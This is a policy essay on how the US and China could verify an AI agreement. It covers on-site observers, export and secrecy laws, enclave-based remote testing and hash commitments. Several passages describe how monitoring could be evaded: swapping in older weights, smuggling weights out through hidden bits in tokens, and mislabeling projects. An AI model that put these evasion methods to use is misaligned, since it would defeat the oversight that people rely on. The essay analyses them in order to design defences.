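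RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and suggests that the United States may do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to cooperate on technical work. It draws on the Cold War history of permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues note that the locks were then simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Explaining how to find the upper limit of a model's hacking skill would reveal a good deal more.

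This ranking is awkward for joint staffing, because the research that most needs watching is also the hardest to share. But it suggests that the two sides could start by building and testing verification tools together, and bring foreign colleagues into dangerous-capability research only if that went well.

### Have the secrets leaked already?

In AI Frontiers, Choussat and Khoja argue that the concern is exaggerated. They think giving inspectors wide access to AI companies would change little, because information already flows freely. Employees move between companies, publish research and describe breakthroughs on internal chat. Even if companies stopped all that, a state could bribe or coerce staff, break into networks or plant spyware in equipment before delivery. If one country raced ahead, its rival would soon have its methods anyway.

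Recent evidence supports much of this. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from December that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of 5 on a RAND scale for protecting model weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminals but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from a small Indian security firm broke into OpenAI in September.

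Rivals can also learn from a model without entering the building. The same month, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In distillation, a company collects a model's answers and trains another model on them (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026).

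But the distillation campaigns suggest that the leaks have limits. A company that already had the weights and training methods of the best American models would have little need to question them on such a scale. This is only weak evidence, because China's intelligence services might hold secrets that they don't share with its companies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how American companies are trying to improve their security by recruiting former intelligence staff. If these efforts succeed, less would leak without a treaty, so a treaty that guaranteed access would give away more by comparison each year.

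Even a successful thief gets much less than an inspector, who can come back every day and ask what a confusing file means. The thief has to stay hidden and may lose access when someone changes a password. The inspector also learns which ideas failed, which can save a rival months of work.

Suppose a spy copies all of a company's methods once a year, and the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. Just before the next theft, the rival needs about three times as much computation as the company for the same result. Halfway through the year, it needs about 1.7 times as much (the square root of three). With daily access to the methods, the gap almost disappears. A leading state would notice losing that lead, even if it already assumed that spies were at work.

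Under a halt, though, the difference would be smaller, because companies would no longer be allowed to look for better methods. Choussat and Khoja's case is therefore stronger for ordinary company research under an agreement than today. It is weakest for a government laboratory that tests hacking or weapons skills, because such a laboratory may be better guarded than a company and the secrets at risk would include the country's own vulnerabilities.

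### Managed access

Managed access reduces what inspectors learn by setting agreed limits on an inspection, so the host can shield unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's detailed rules, the host of a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to whether a listed chemical is present, or let inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

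Other agreements limit where or when inspections take place. Vaynman and Volpe mention the Korean armistice, under which inspectors counted weapons only at designated ports, and the 1987 missile treaty, whose inspections ended after a set period.

In the hacking laboratory, the host could use managed access to hide quite a lot without weakening the inspection much. It could replace the names of the practice targets with numbers, keep visitors away from the security office and bring them in through a separate entrance, and let only one inspector read the training examples.

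Two of the chemical inspection rules would work badly for AI research, however. A chemist can test a sample for sarin and learn nothing else about the factory, but there is no comparable test for banned AI research. Logging off the computers would hide the experiment's code and records, which the inspector came to see.

Secret military jobs on the machines used for exempt research are the most difficult case. If the host may withhold the details of any job it labels military, it can give that label to a banned project. Letting the inspector see each hidden job's size and the monthly total would at least limit how much banned training the label could cover. A simpler rule would keep military work off any cluster used for exempt research. The host would need more machines, but an inspector who found a hidden job there would know something was wrong.

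### The risks to the visitor

A visitor's government takes risks too. The host might use an observer's favorable reports on an honest project to protect a dishonest one elsewhere. It might also tamper with the tools the observer relies on, perhaps by adding the kind of hidden flaw Bucknall and colleagues warn about.

Visitors also give information away. If an observer suddenly asks about one job out of thousands, the host may guess that the observer's government has a source inside the laboratory. Foreign colleagues also bring skills, and could teach the host's team more than they learn from it.

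The host's intelligence service could study an inspector's debts, friendships and frustrations in order to recruit them, and a recruited inspector could do serious damage by falsely reporting that all was well. Besides rotating inspectors, their government could send them in pairs and interview them regularly in their home country. If that government asked even one inspector to spy, the host would have reason to treat them all as spies, and the honest ones would lose the access that made their work worthwhile.

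## Which laws keep foreign observers out?

Managed access is useful only if the host can legally let the visitor in. In the United States or China today, a laboratory that showed its code to a rival's observer could break the law, even if its own government had encouraged the visit. An official can waive some of these rules for one person, but only a legislature can change others.

### When showing counts as exporting

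American export law also applies inside the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export". Under BIS's *Export* (2016), the regulation that defines the term, the export counts as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Explaining a controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in Maryland is therefore legally much the same as sending the explanation to China.

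CustomsMobile's *Release* (2016) reproduces the companion rule, under which a conversation or a visual inspection that reveals technology can release it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's explanation of its rules to note that a glance is not necessarily enough. In the hacking laboratory, an observer who counted busy chips would probably receive nothing controlled. A log reviewer who read the training code would receive whatever technology it contained, as would a foreign colleague who helped write the code.

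Whether they would need a license depends on what the government controls, and AI models are now mostly off its lists. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the 2025 draft's limit on new training. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS removed the control on weights on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

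A laboratory can usually share unlisted technology with a Chinese citizen without a license, unless it knows of a prohibited use, such as work for Chinese military intelligence. It can share published technology even more freely, so models that anyone can download raise few problems. The rules also exempt research whose results the scientists intend to publish. A laboratory that kept its training recipes secret for safety reasons would probably lose that exemption.

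BIS still controls know-how for making advanced chips and some software and technology for breaking into computers. The hacking model, its training examples or both might fall into the second group. An exception lets security researchers share many such items abroad, but it mostly excludes Chinese government users. The hacking experiment, which an observer would most want to see, is therefore one of the few that might need a license.

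### A control that arrived by letter

The government can also suddenly restrict a particular model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not identify its foreign customers at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, until a second letter exempted them for Mythos two weeks later. Commerce withdrew the whole requirement on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

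The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review argues that an ordinary user sees a model's answers but not its weights or code, so the company has not released the technology. BIS had long taken a similar view of cloud software. But access to the weights probably is a release, and many observers and nearly all foreign colleagues would need that access. A court ruling for ordinary users might therefore not help these observers and colleagues, and a single letter could end a posting that took months to arrange.

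### The November 2026 chip rule

The rule that removed the control on weights also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. BIS (2026) says the restriction is meant to stop companies from avoiding existing controls by using data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that work as one system count together toward the threshold.

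An observer who only reads records would not trigger this rule, and neither would an experiment on eight chips. A large shared facility might trigger it if it ran Chinese companies' models on American hardware.

The rule also affects where such a facility could be. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses, except for certain buyers with American headquarters. An international laboratory in Singapore would be neutral ground, but the United States would have to approve the export of its chips.

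### Weapons and classified information

The State Department's arms-export rules are stricter than those of BIS. They would apply if a model or its technical data counted as military equipment on the US Munitions List, as a hacking model built for the armed forces might. Showing such data to a foreigner counts as exporting it to every country where that person has ever been a citizen. BIS would treat an inspector who had given up Chinese citizenship for Canadian as a Canadian, but the State Department would also treat showing them the data as an export to China. Its policy is to deny licenses for China. Congress also suspended arms licenses for China after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, although the president can lift the suspension by reporting that doing so is in the national interest.

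Foreign citizens can't hold an American security clearance. An agency may grant limited access to someone with a rare skill, but normally only to information that the United States could already give that person's government. Most information is classified under presidential orders, so a president who wanted an observer to see a classified test could usually permit it. Nuclear weapons data is an exception because a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, protects it. The Act allows the government to share the data only under formal agreements, mostly with military allies, so a Chinese observer could hardly watch the Energy Department test whether a model can explain how to build a nuclear bomb.

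### Nationality bans at laboratories

Some American laboratories exclude people by nationality, regardless of what they would see there. Since April 15, 2025, federal law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the national security laboratories, such as Los Alamos. In a notice to its users titled *NDAA*, Los Alamos National Laboratory said it would withdraw both physical and computer access from citizens of those countries.

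Under the waiver described in CustomsMobile's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, the energy secretary must certify to Congress, at least 30 days before admitting a foreign visitor, that the visit serves national security and will reveal no classified or restricted data. Syfert's *10 U.S.C. § 6222* adds that a background check must have found no undisclosed military or intelligence ties. These terms could work for a delegation on a short visit but suit a resident observer badly, because the government would have to promise in advance that someone whose job is to observe would see nothing secret.

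Congress adopted the ban even though the Biden administration had objected, according to the American Institute of Physics, that it would "severely limit our ability to engage" Chinese and Russian experts on preventing the spread of weapons. That warning applies equally well to AI.

Elsewhere, foreigners face reviews more often than bans. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that the ban did not cover the Energy Department's other laboratories. Berkeley Lab, one of these, tells staff to allow 60 days for the department to approve a visitor from a sensitive country. The *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, proposed a wider ban on certain foreign nationals at national laboratories.

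The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has renewed in its spending laws since 2011, restricts cooperation between governments and does not bar individuals by nationality. It forbids NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, and bars NASA from paying to host official Chinese visitors. Either agency may go ahead with an activity if it consults the FBI, certifies that the activity will not transfer sensitive technology or involve known human rights abusers, and gives Congress 30 days' notice. NASA used this exception to let American scientists apply to study Chinese moon samples.

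The amendment would not stop the Commerce Department from admitting an observer, but it could prevent the White House science office from running a joint program with the Chinese government. It applies only to bilateral work, so a laboratory with many member states might avoid it. Congress could easily write a similar clause for AI, and narrower restrictions already exist. In July 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe, the National Science Foundation barred grant recipients from using its money for research with organizations on certain government blacklists. A university could not spend such a grant on joint work with a blacklisted Chinese laboratory.

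### A Chinese observer in Maryland

The 2025 ban would not apply to a Chinese observer posted to CAISI, the American testing center, because CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a national security laboratory.

The observer would first need a visa, and a Chinese official who wants to work on advanced computing can expect a long security review. NIST would then have to approve access to its buildings. Boulder Reporting Lab quotes a March 2026 email telling staff that there was "no explicit ban" on researchers from any country. But researchers heard that a senior official would have to personally approve each foreign colleague, and that those from high-risk countries, including China, would be reviewed first. These reviews were for research associates, and an observer who reported to Beijing could expect a stricter one.

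Once inside, the observer could watch tests of downloadable models without an export license, as long as the testers used no controlled hacking tools. Watching the hacking experiment might require a license. CAISI or another responsible agency would apply for it to BIS, which is in the same department as CAISI. The license would have to list the technology the observer might see, which is awkward when the purpose of the visit is to find out what the laboratory is doing.

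CAISI would also need a company's permission to show its unreleased model to the observer, because a federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The unpublished White House framework for testing new models might also prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says this is unclear. The observer could not attend classified tests unless the president made an exception.

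A posting to London would avoid part of this, because British and EU export rules mostly apply when technology leaves the territory, not when a foreigner sees it inside. But American controls follow American technology abroad, so the British institute could still need a US license before showing a Chinese citizen something on the American lists. An American exception for friendly governments would not remove that requirement, because it covers their own official use and, according to eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, excludes cybersecurity items.

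### Chinese secrecy, data and export laws

Chinese law depends less on lists than on what officials consider sensitive. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science, technology and the economy as well as defense. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. The law does allow foreigners to learn state secrets in the course of their work, under separate government procedures.

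China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, extends beyond classified material to other documents and data that bear on national security and interests. Stealing or buying these for a foreign party, or illegally supplying them to one, can be espionage. An observer's job is to collect such material and report it to a foreign government. Official permission should make that lawful, but its limits could be disputed. Suppose the agreement lets an American observer read the hacking team's job records, and one record mentions a military customer. If the observer reports this, Chinese investigators could say the permission never covered it.

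China's Data Security Law of 2021 would affect an observer's report. "Important data" needs an official security assessment before it leaves the country, and even letting someone abroad read it can count as sending it out. Regulators decide what is important, and training logs might not qualify. The law also forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without approval. A treaty inspectorate is arguably neither, but few laboratory directors would share data on that basis without written permission.

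China also has something close to a deemed export rule. Its Export Control Law of 2020 applies when a Chinese citizen or organization supplies a controlled item to a foreigner, not only when the item crosses the border. A separate catalog of restricted technologies includes some kinds of AI, and the commerce ministry would probably have to decide whether a training method was covered.

These laws put the greatest risk on Chinese staff. Suppose a researcher in Shanghai tells an international body that a project has been misrepresented. If officials consider the information a state secret or intelligence, the usual penalty for illegally supplying it to a foreign organization is five to ten years in prison. Especially serious cases can bring a life sentence, and the criminal code allows the death penalty for particularly grave harm. People with access to state secrets also need approval to travel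 abroad, so the researcher could not count on leaving first. The 2025 draft's ban on retaliation against whistleblowers would offer little protection unless China also changed these laws or officially authorized the reporting channel.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also makes Americans suspicious of Chinese observers, because it requires citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. MeriTalk quotes Paul Dabbar, a former Energy Department official, telling Congress that Chinese citizens must hand over information when the state directs them to. The law changes little for an official observer, who would report to Beijing anyway, but it matters more for a Chinese researcher hired by an international laboratory, whose contract would promise confidentiality.

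### An American observer in Shanghai

An American posted to the Shanghai AI Laboratory would need a visa and, ideally, accreditation that describes the work. The laboratory would have to sort its files into those open to the observer, those that require approval, and those that are off limits. Other officials would handle approvals for state secrets, controlled technology and data in the observer's reports. China's government could coordinate this if it wanted to, but the observer would need the permissions in writing because one office's permission might not bind another.

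The observer would also remain subject to American law. Reading Chinese records needs no American license, but explaining controlled technology to the Chinese team would be an export. An observer can try to avoid this by saying little, but a foreign colleague under joint staffing would have to give technical advice as part of the job. A posting to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be harder still, because the academy is on BIS's blacklist and even American technology that isn't on the control list would generally need a license to be sent there.

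### How chemical inspectors get in

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with most of these problems through treaty terms and national laws. Each state receives the names of proposed inspectors and has 30 days to reject any of them. It must then give the others visas valid for at least two years, so it can't block an inspection by delaying the paperwork. During a visit, the inspectors have the same protection from arrest as diplomats, and the host may not seize their papers. Only the head of the OPCW can waive their immunity.

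The treaty alone did not give foreigners a right to enter American companies' premises. Congress passed an implementing law in 1998, under which the government asks the owner for consent and, if the owner refuses, asks a judge for a warrant. A company can sue the US government for damage that an inspector causes. The law also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty.

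Export rules needed an exception too. The exception in the eCFR allows inspectors to receive controlled technology at a chemical site by looking at equipment and talking to staff. It also lets them use abroad the technical knowledge they gained in the United States. An AI observer would receive the same kinds of disclosures, so BIS could copy much of the wording. But the exception does not let chemical samples leave the country. The closest AI equivalent would be a rule that the observer may read code and inspect a model but may not take copies.

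### Why the nuclear exclusion would be a bad model

The United States also admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require countries it recognizes as having nuclear weapons to do so. Under an agreement in force since 1980, the United States gives the agency a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The list leaves out sites "with direct national security significance", and the United States decides which those are. An additional protocol, in force since 2009, has a similar exclusion for locations and information.

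This exclusion does little harm because everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons, and the inspections were never meant to show that it has none. Under an AI agreement, however, either government could declare its hacking laboratory a national security site and let foreign observers see only the least important experiments.

A treaty could reduce the damage by forbidding exempt research at any site closed to foreign observers. A government could still close a laboratory to them, but the laboratory would lose its permission to do dangerous work. Secret research could continue there, but the host government would have no lawful explanation if other evidence of it came to light.

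### What officials could permit, and what needs new legislation

| American barrier | What officials can do now | What needs legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed exports | License one observer, or write an exception for all inspectors | Nothing |
| National security laboratories | Waive the ban for one person, with notice to Congress | Routine access for observers |
| Wolf Amendment | Certify one activity, with notice to Congress | Open-ended bilateral programs at NASA or the White House science office |
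| Classified information | Allow disclosure of most of it by presidential decision | Nuclear weapons data outside the existing system of agreements |
| Private laboratories | Ask the company | Entry without its consent |
| Immunity | Accredit the observer as a diplomat | Immunity for a new body's staff, unless a treaty provides it |

BIS might not have to write a new exception for government laboratories, because the eCFR already includes one for US government programs with foreign governments or international organizations. The program must have a legal basis, which a treaty could supply, and the president must control it by other means. The exception can't override a statute, so it would not get a Chinese citizen into Los Alamos.

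In China, ministries could grant most of the individual permissions. The standing committee of the national legislature would have to ratify a treaty that conflicted with existing law, and it can also amend the secrecy, data and export laws.

The two governments could therefore begin a small exchange with permits alone, if they were willing. The Chinese observer could watch CAISI test downloadable models for dangerous skills other than hacking, and the American could do the same in Shanghai. Neither posting would involve a company's secrets or a national security laboratory, and each government would learn how long the other took to issue permits.

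## Could remote access replace people on site?

A foreign examiner who works from another country needs no visa, building pass or background check. If only a test score reaches the examiner, the host has probably exported very little, and a few tests would use far too little computing power to fall under the November 2026 chip rule on remote use. Remote access would therefore avoid many of the legal problems of a resident observer, but the examiner would need to be able to trust the answers.

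### How a remote check would work

Suppose the hacking laboratory is in the United States and the examiner is in Beijing. A check would have four steps.

1. The laboratory commits to a record. It stores its code, training examples, weights and run logs, and puts each file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The examiner receives only the strings. Nobody can work out a file from its string, but changing one character of the file produces a different string, so the laboratory can't quietly rewrite its record later.
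2. The examiner sends a question in the form of a program. The program might count the training rounds in the logs, or test the model on new practice targets. The laboratory reads the code to make sure that it can't carry secrets out, then approves it.
3. The program runs in a sealed environment. The laboratory's files and the examiner's targets enter separately, and neither side can look inside.
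4. Only the agreed answer leaves, for instance "58 of 100 targets" or "the files match the strings".

The sealed environment could be a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Both sides also need to know what software is running inside, and they check this through attestation. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that only a genuine chip from that manufacturer could hold. Each side sends in its data only if this hash matches that of the software it approved.

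A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed, but the record could have been false from the start. The examiner can test for this by re-running some of the declared work. The hacking experiment takes about 21 hours at full speed. If the team saved a checkpoint every hour, the examiner could choose an hour at random, have the sealed environment repeat that hour's training from the previous checkpoint with the recorded examples, and see whether the result matched the next checkpoint. If the team had secretly trained on something else in that hour, the result wouldn't match.

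Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 randomly chosen checks have a 96% chance of exposing a data center that falsifies one record in a thousand, however much work it does. An examiner could check a much larger share of a small laboratory's work. If five of the laboratory's experiments had false records and the examiner re-ran half of all its experiments, chosen at random, the chance of re-running at least one of the five would be 97%. In the earlier formula, re-running an experiment brings *r* close to 100% if its record is false, but barely raises *r* if the record is true and only the experiment's stated purpose is false.

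Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips round numbers, so the result depends on the order in which they add them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, argues that another computer can reproduce a model's answers exactly if the host logs details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chips handled together. One commenter accepted this for answering questions but thought it would be much harder for training, because every piece of software would have to behave identically each time. An examiner could tolerate small differences, but a cheat could try to hide something in them.

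### Trials of sealed testing

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for analyzing data without sharing it, ran the first trial, between Anthropic and the British institute, in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used public material in place of secrets: GPT-2, an old and freely available model, and five rows of a biology dataset. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic could read the institute's test code but not its dataset. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

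The first trial with real secrets came almost two years later. Google DeepMind announced it in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two outside groups tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google has not released. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used prompts that no model had seen, on topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither group could see the weights and that Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

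This was an advance, but the trial depended on a good deal of trust in Google. Both sides were supposed to inspect the code or at least confirm that its hidden parts couldn't send data out. Google could not do this for all of its model's software without a large engineering effort, and AVERI accepted the gap. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation.

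The enclave had a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the hacking model's 200 gigabytes of weights would fit only after heavy compression, and the fine-tuning needs eight chips. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that enclaves on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, and Trask and colleagues name large clusters as their next milestone. AVERI's staff also received the model's answers and graded them by hand. A hacking model's answers would be working attacks, so the host would want the grading done inside the enclave.

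More tests are under way. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation, partly to inform voluntary standards. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system for re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It adds that another company, Lucid Computing, operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo sells hardware engineering, so it has a stake in the field, but rival governments would need to see adversarial tests of this kind.

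### Who can trust the chip?

An enclave protects its users unless the operator of the computer and the maker of the chip work together against them. Google and AVERI could reasonably dismiss that possibility. A Chinese examiner testing a model on Nvidia and Intel chips in an American government laboratory could not, because the US government has power over the laboratory and both chipmakers. An American examiner would have the same problem with Huawei's chips in Shanghai. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart also doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state.

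The two states could build the sealed environment together. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), a report from Oxford University's AI governance program, proposed a neutral data center that the parties would jointly build, maintain and secure. The host's ordinary data centers would produce commitments to all their work, using either existing enclave features or new hardware attached to the network. When the examiner wanted to check something, the host would send the underlying data to the neutral center. The center would confirm that the data matched the commitments and then run the agreed tests, without showing either government the other's data. The examiner could keep some of the tests secret.

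This design still needs people on site, because both sides would have to inspect the hardware in every data center involved and monitor it continuously. But those inspectors would look at machines and cables rather than research, so they would learn fewer secrets than an observer who sat with the hacking team.

Two designs from 2026 are meant to work without trust in either side's chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every link between a data center and the outside world. It would compute a hash of everything that passes through and send only the hashes to the examiner. Simple glass splitters would copy the light in the fiber, so the host could see exactly what the examiner's equipment transmits and compute the same hashes independently. Each government could then check the other's electronics.

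The working draft applies a similar idea to the sealed environment. The host, the examiner's government and a third party would supply at least three small clusters, kept in a guarded room inside the host's building. Every cluster would receive the same data and perform the same check, and a result would leave the room only if their results matched. The examiner's machines could read the host's secrets but would have no way to send them to the examiner's government. The draft does not yet settle some practical questions, including how to power the machines without leaking information through the power supply.

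Estimates of readiness depend heavily on how much of the system they cover.

| Tool | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Available immediately (Scher and Thiergart) |
| A demonstration of the gateway | A small team of engineers for a few months (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Checking hardware placed outside the AI chips | Perhaps as little as several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) |
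| Verified rules for computation in data centers generally | Not possible today, but likely after a few years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |
| New checking features inside AI chips | Several years before enough chips have them (Harack and colleagues) |

The short estimates are for building a prototype, which would still have to withstand attack by a state's best engineers. Harack and colleagues also say the cost and difficulty of installing the network hardware at scale remain uncertain. The working draft's target of installation within weeks or months, at less than a tenth of the cost of the monitored hardware, is a design requirement, not a forecast.

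### What nuclear cameras and seals can do alone

The International Atomic Energy Agency has combined remote equipment with visits for decades. Its cameras film storage pools and doorways, its sensors record radiation, and its seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Some of the equipment sends encrypted data straight to the agency's offices, which has allowed inspectors to visit some plants less often.

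Inspectors still have to install all this, check that each camera points at the right door, and replace the seals. With one common type, technicians in Vienna check that nobody has swapped a returned seal by comparing the scratches inside it with a picture taken before an inspector attached it. The seal provides no evidence about a container that the inspector never saw.

The equipment also works only as long as the host allows it to. In December 2002 North Korea broke the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. In 2021 Iran stopped handing over recordings from some cameras, and in 2022 it had many of them removed. The agency later said it had lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges. In both cases the agency knew at once that something was wrong, but it didn't know what happened next.

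An AI laboratory could use the same equipment for a narrower purpose. A camera can show that nobody has opened the rack or plugged in another cable since the last visit, although it can't show what a chip is computing. The remote tools depend on the rack and its cabling staying unchanged between visits.

### The same violations, from near and far

| Violation | Remote examiner | People on site |
|---|---|---|
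| Oversized run | Almost certainly, on connected chips | Probably, including on chips that the host left unconnected |
| Mislabeled project | Seldom, because the record can be true | Probably, if a foreign colleague takes part in the team's discussions |
| Copied weights | Perhaps, if they cross a monitored link | Only if somebody sees or searches the person carrying them |
| Unrecorded work | Perhaps on connected chips, and not at all on others | Perhaps, if they find an unlisted machine or hear about the work |

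Remote checks work best for detecting an oversized run, because it has to use many chips for a long time. The examiner can add up the declared computation and compare it with the chips' capacity. If the declared computation took up all the available time on 400 connected H100s, those chips couldn't also have completed a secret run.

Electricity readings could help find unrecorded work on the same chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores this with an Nvidia H200 by hiding episodes of training among work the operator has declared as answering users. Measuring each chip's current should be more sensitive than metering a whole building, but someone has to fit the sensors, and both sides have to trust them.

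A monitored link protects against the copying of weights better at a small laboratory than at a large one. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about a tenth of a bit in each token of a model's answers, even if an examiner re-ran the work. With 200,000 chips answering users at full capacity, the operator could smuggle out a terabyte, enough for a very large model, in under three days. With eight chips at the same rate per chip, smuggling out the hacking model's 200 gigabytes would take about 32 years, but a page describing a new training method would take only about 15 seconds.

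The remote examiner is at the greatest disadvantage when a project is mislabeled. A sealed environment works only if software can answer the examiner's question. Researchers have built comparable systems for nuclear warheads, which analyze an object's radiation and show inspectors only whether it passes, but a research project's purpose has no comparable signal to measure. The working draft suggests that AI agents could read the records inside the sealed environment and return a verdict. Critics of the draft replied that such agents would raise many false alarms, and that a cheat could hide among them until the examiner learned to ignore the warnings.

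### Is this the machine the host described?

A remote examiner can inspect only the systems the host connects. Attestation can prove that a genuine chip is running the approved software, but the host could use that chip only for demonstrations and run its real experiments on other hardware. The host could also load an earlier version of the hacking model, which breaks into 20 targets, and delete the version that breaks into 60 from the record. The examiner's checks would still pass, because the hashes would match and repeated runs would give the right result.

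Commitments prevent this only if something outside the host's control records which weights the laboratory actually uses. Someone therefore has to visit the laboratory, count its chips and check that every cable leads to the monitored link. This would be a huge job at a site with 100,000 chips, but two technicians could probably check a separate building with eight chips in a day, then leave cameras and seals to show any later changes.

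Even then, the examiner would know only about that building. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as dangerous work needs fewer chips, the search for hidden chips will become unworkable first, while monitoring of known sites should continue to work. The 2026 designs do not cover hidden sites.

### Should states wait for better tools?

Scher and Thiergart found that most of the verification methods in their survey need years of research. They argue that states could begin without these methods, since greater physical access could often take the place of technology. Most drafts also seem to rely on physical access. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, while only three include re-running declared work.

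This argument is strong for checks that mostly involve counting, because an inspector can count chips today without learning much else. It is weaker for exempt research. Replacing a sealed test of the hacking model with greater access means letting a foreigner read the training examples and results, and Whole-Lab Inspection would extend that kind of access to an entire company. Harack and colleagues accept that states could set up checks by people comparatively quickly, but consider such checks too insecure and unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

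Exempt research is easier to monitor remotely than the AI industry in general, which is what most of the long estimates cover. A separate laboratory may have a few dozen chips and no outside customers, and it can tolerate a delay while an examiner repeats its work. A jointly built sealed room for such a laboratory might be ready years before a system that covers every data center. But it took almost two years to get from GPT-2 and five rows of data to one small commercial model, even though the organizations involved wanted to cooperate. An agreement that had to start next year would need to rely on people on site at first.

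### Remote checks with visits on demand

Several designs combine remote monitoring with inspectors on site. In the arrangement Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient for declared sites, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, alongside cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeated runs. More reliable tools would later reduce the need for people. The working draft proposes constant monitoring of entrances, cables and radio signals, with inspectors occasionally examining a random sample of the equipment.

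For the hacking laboratory, a mixed design could begin with a visit by technicians from both sides, who would list the chips and seal the racks. The laboratory would then send its hashes every day, and the examiner would choose some experiments to re-run in a jointly guarded room. Inspectors would return a few times a year on dates the host couldn't predict, and would also come within a day if a seal broke or a re-run gave the wrong result.

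Many of those alarms would have innocent causes, such as disk failures and software bugs. The agreement wouldn't last long if every mismatch led to an accusation, but a host that was cheating could also blame a bug. The two sides should therefore agree in advance on how to respond to an alarm, for example by first repeating the run on a second machine, then asking the host for an explanation, then sending someone to the site. A log of past faults would help them notice a laboratory that had far more faults than others.

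The host might refuse or delay the visit. Koopmanschap and Barten would switch off any chips whose activity nobody can verify, and keep checking that they stay off. An exempt laboratory could follow the same rule until the inspectors arrived. This would reduce what a guilty host could gain by stalling, though an innocent host would lose a few days' work on a small number of chips.

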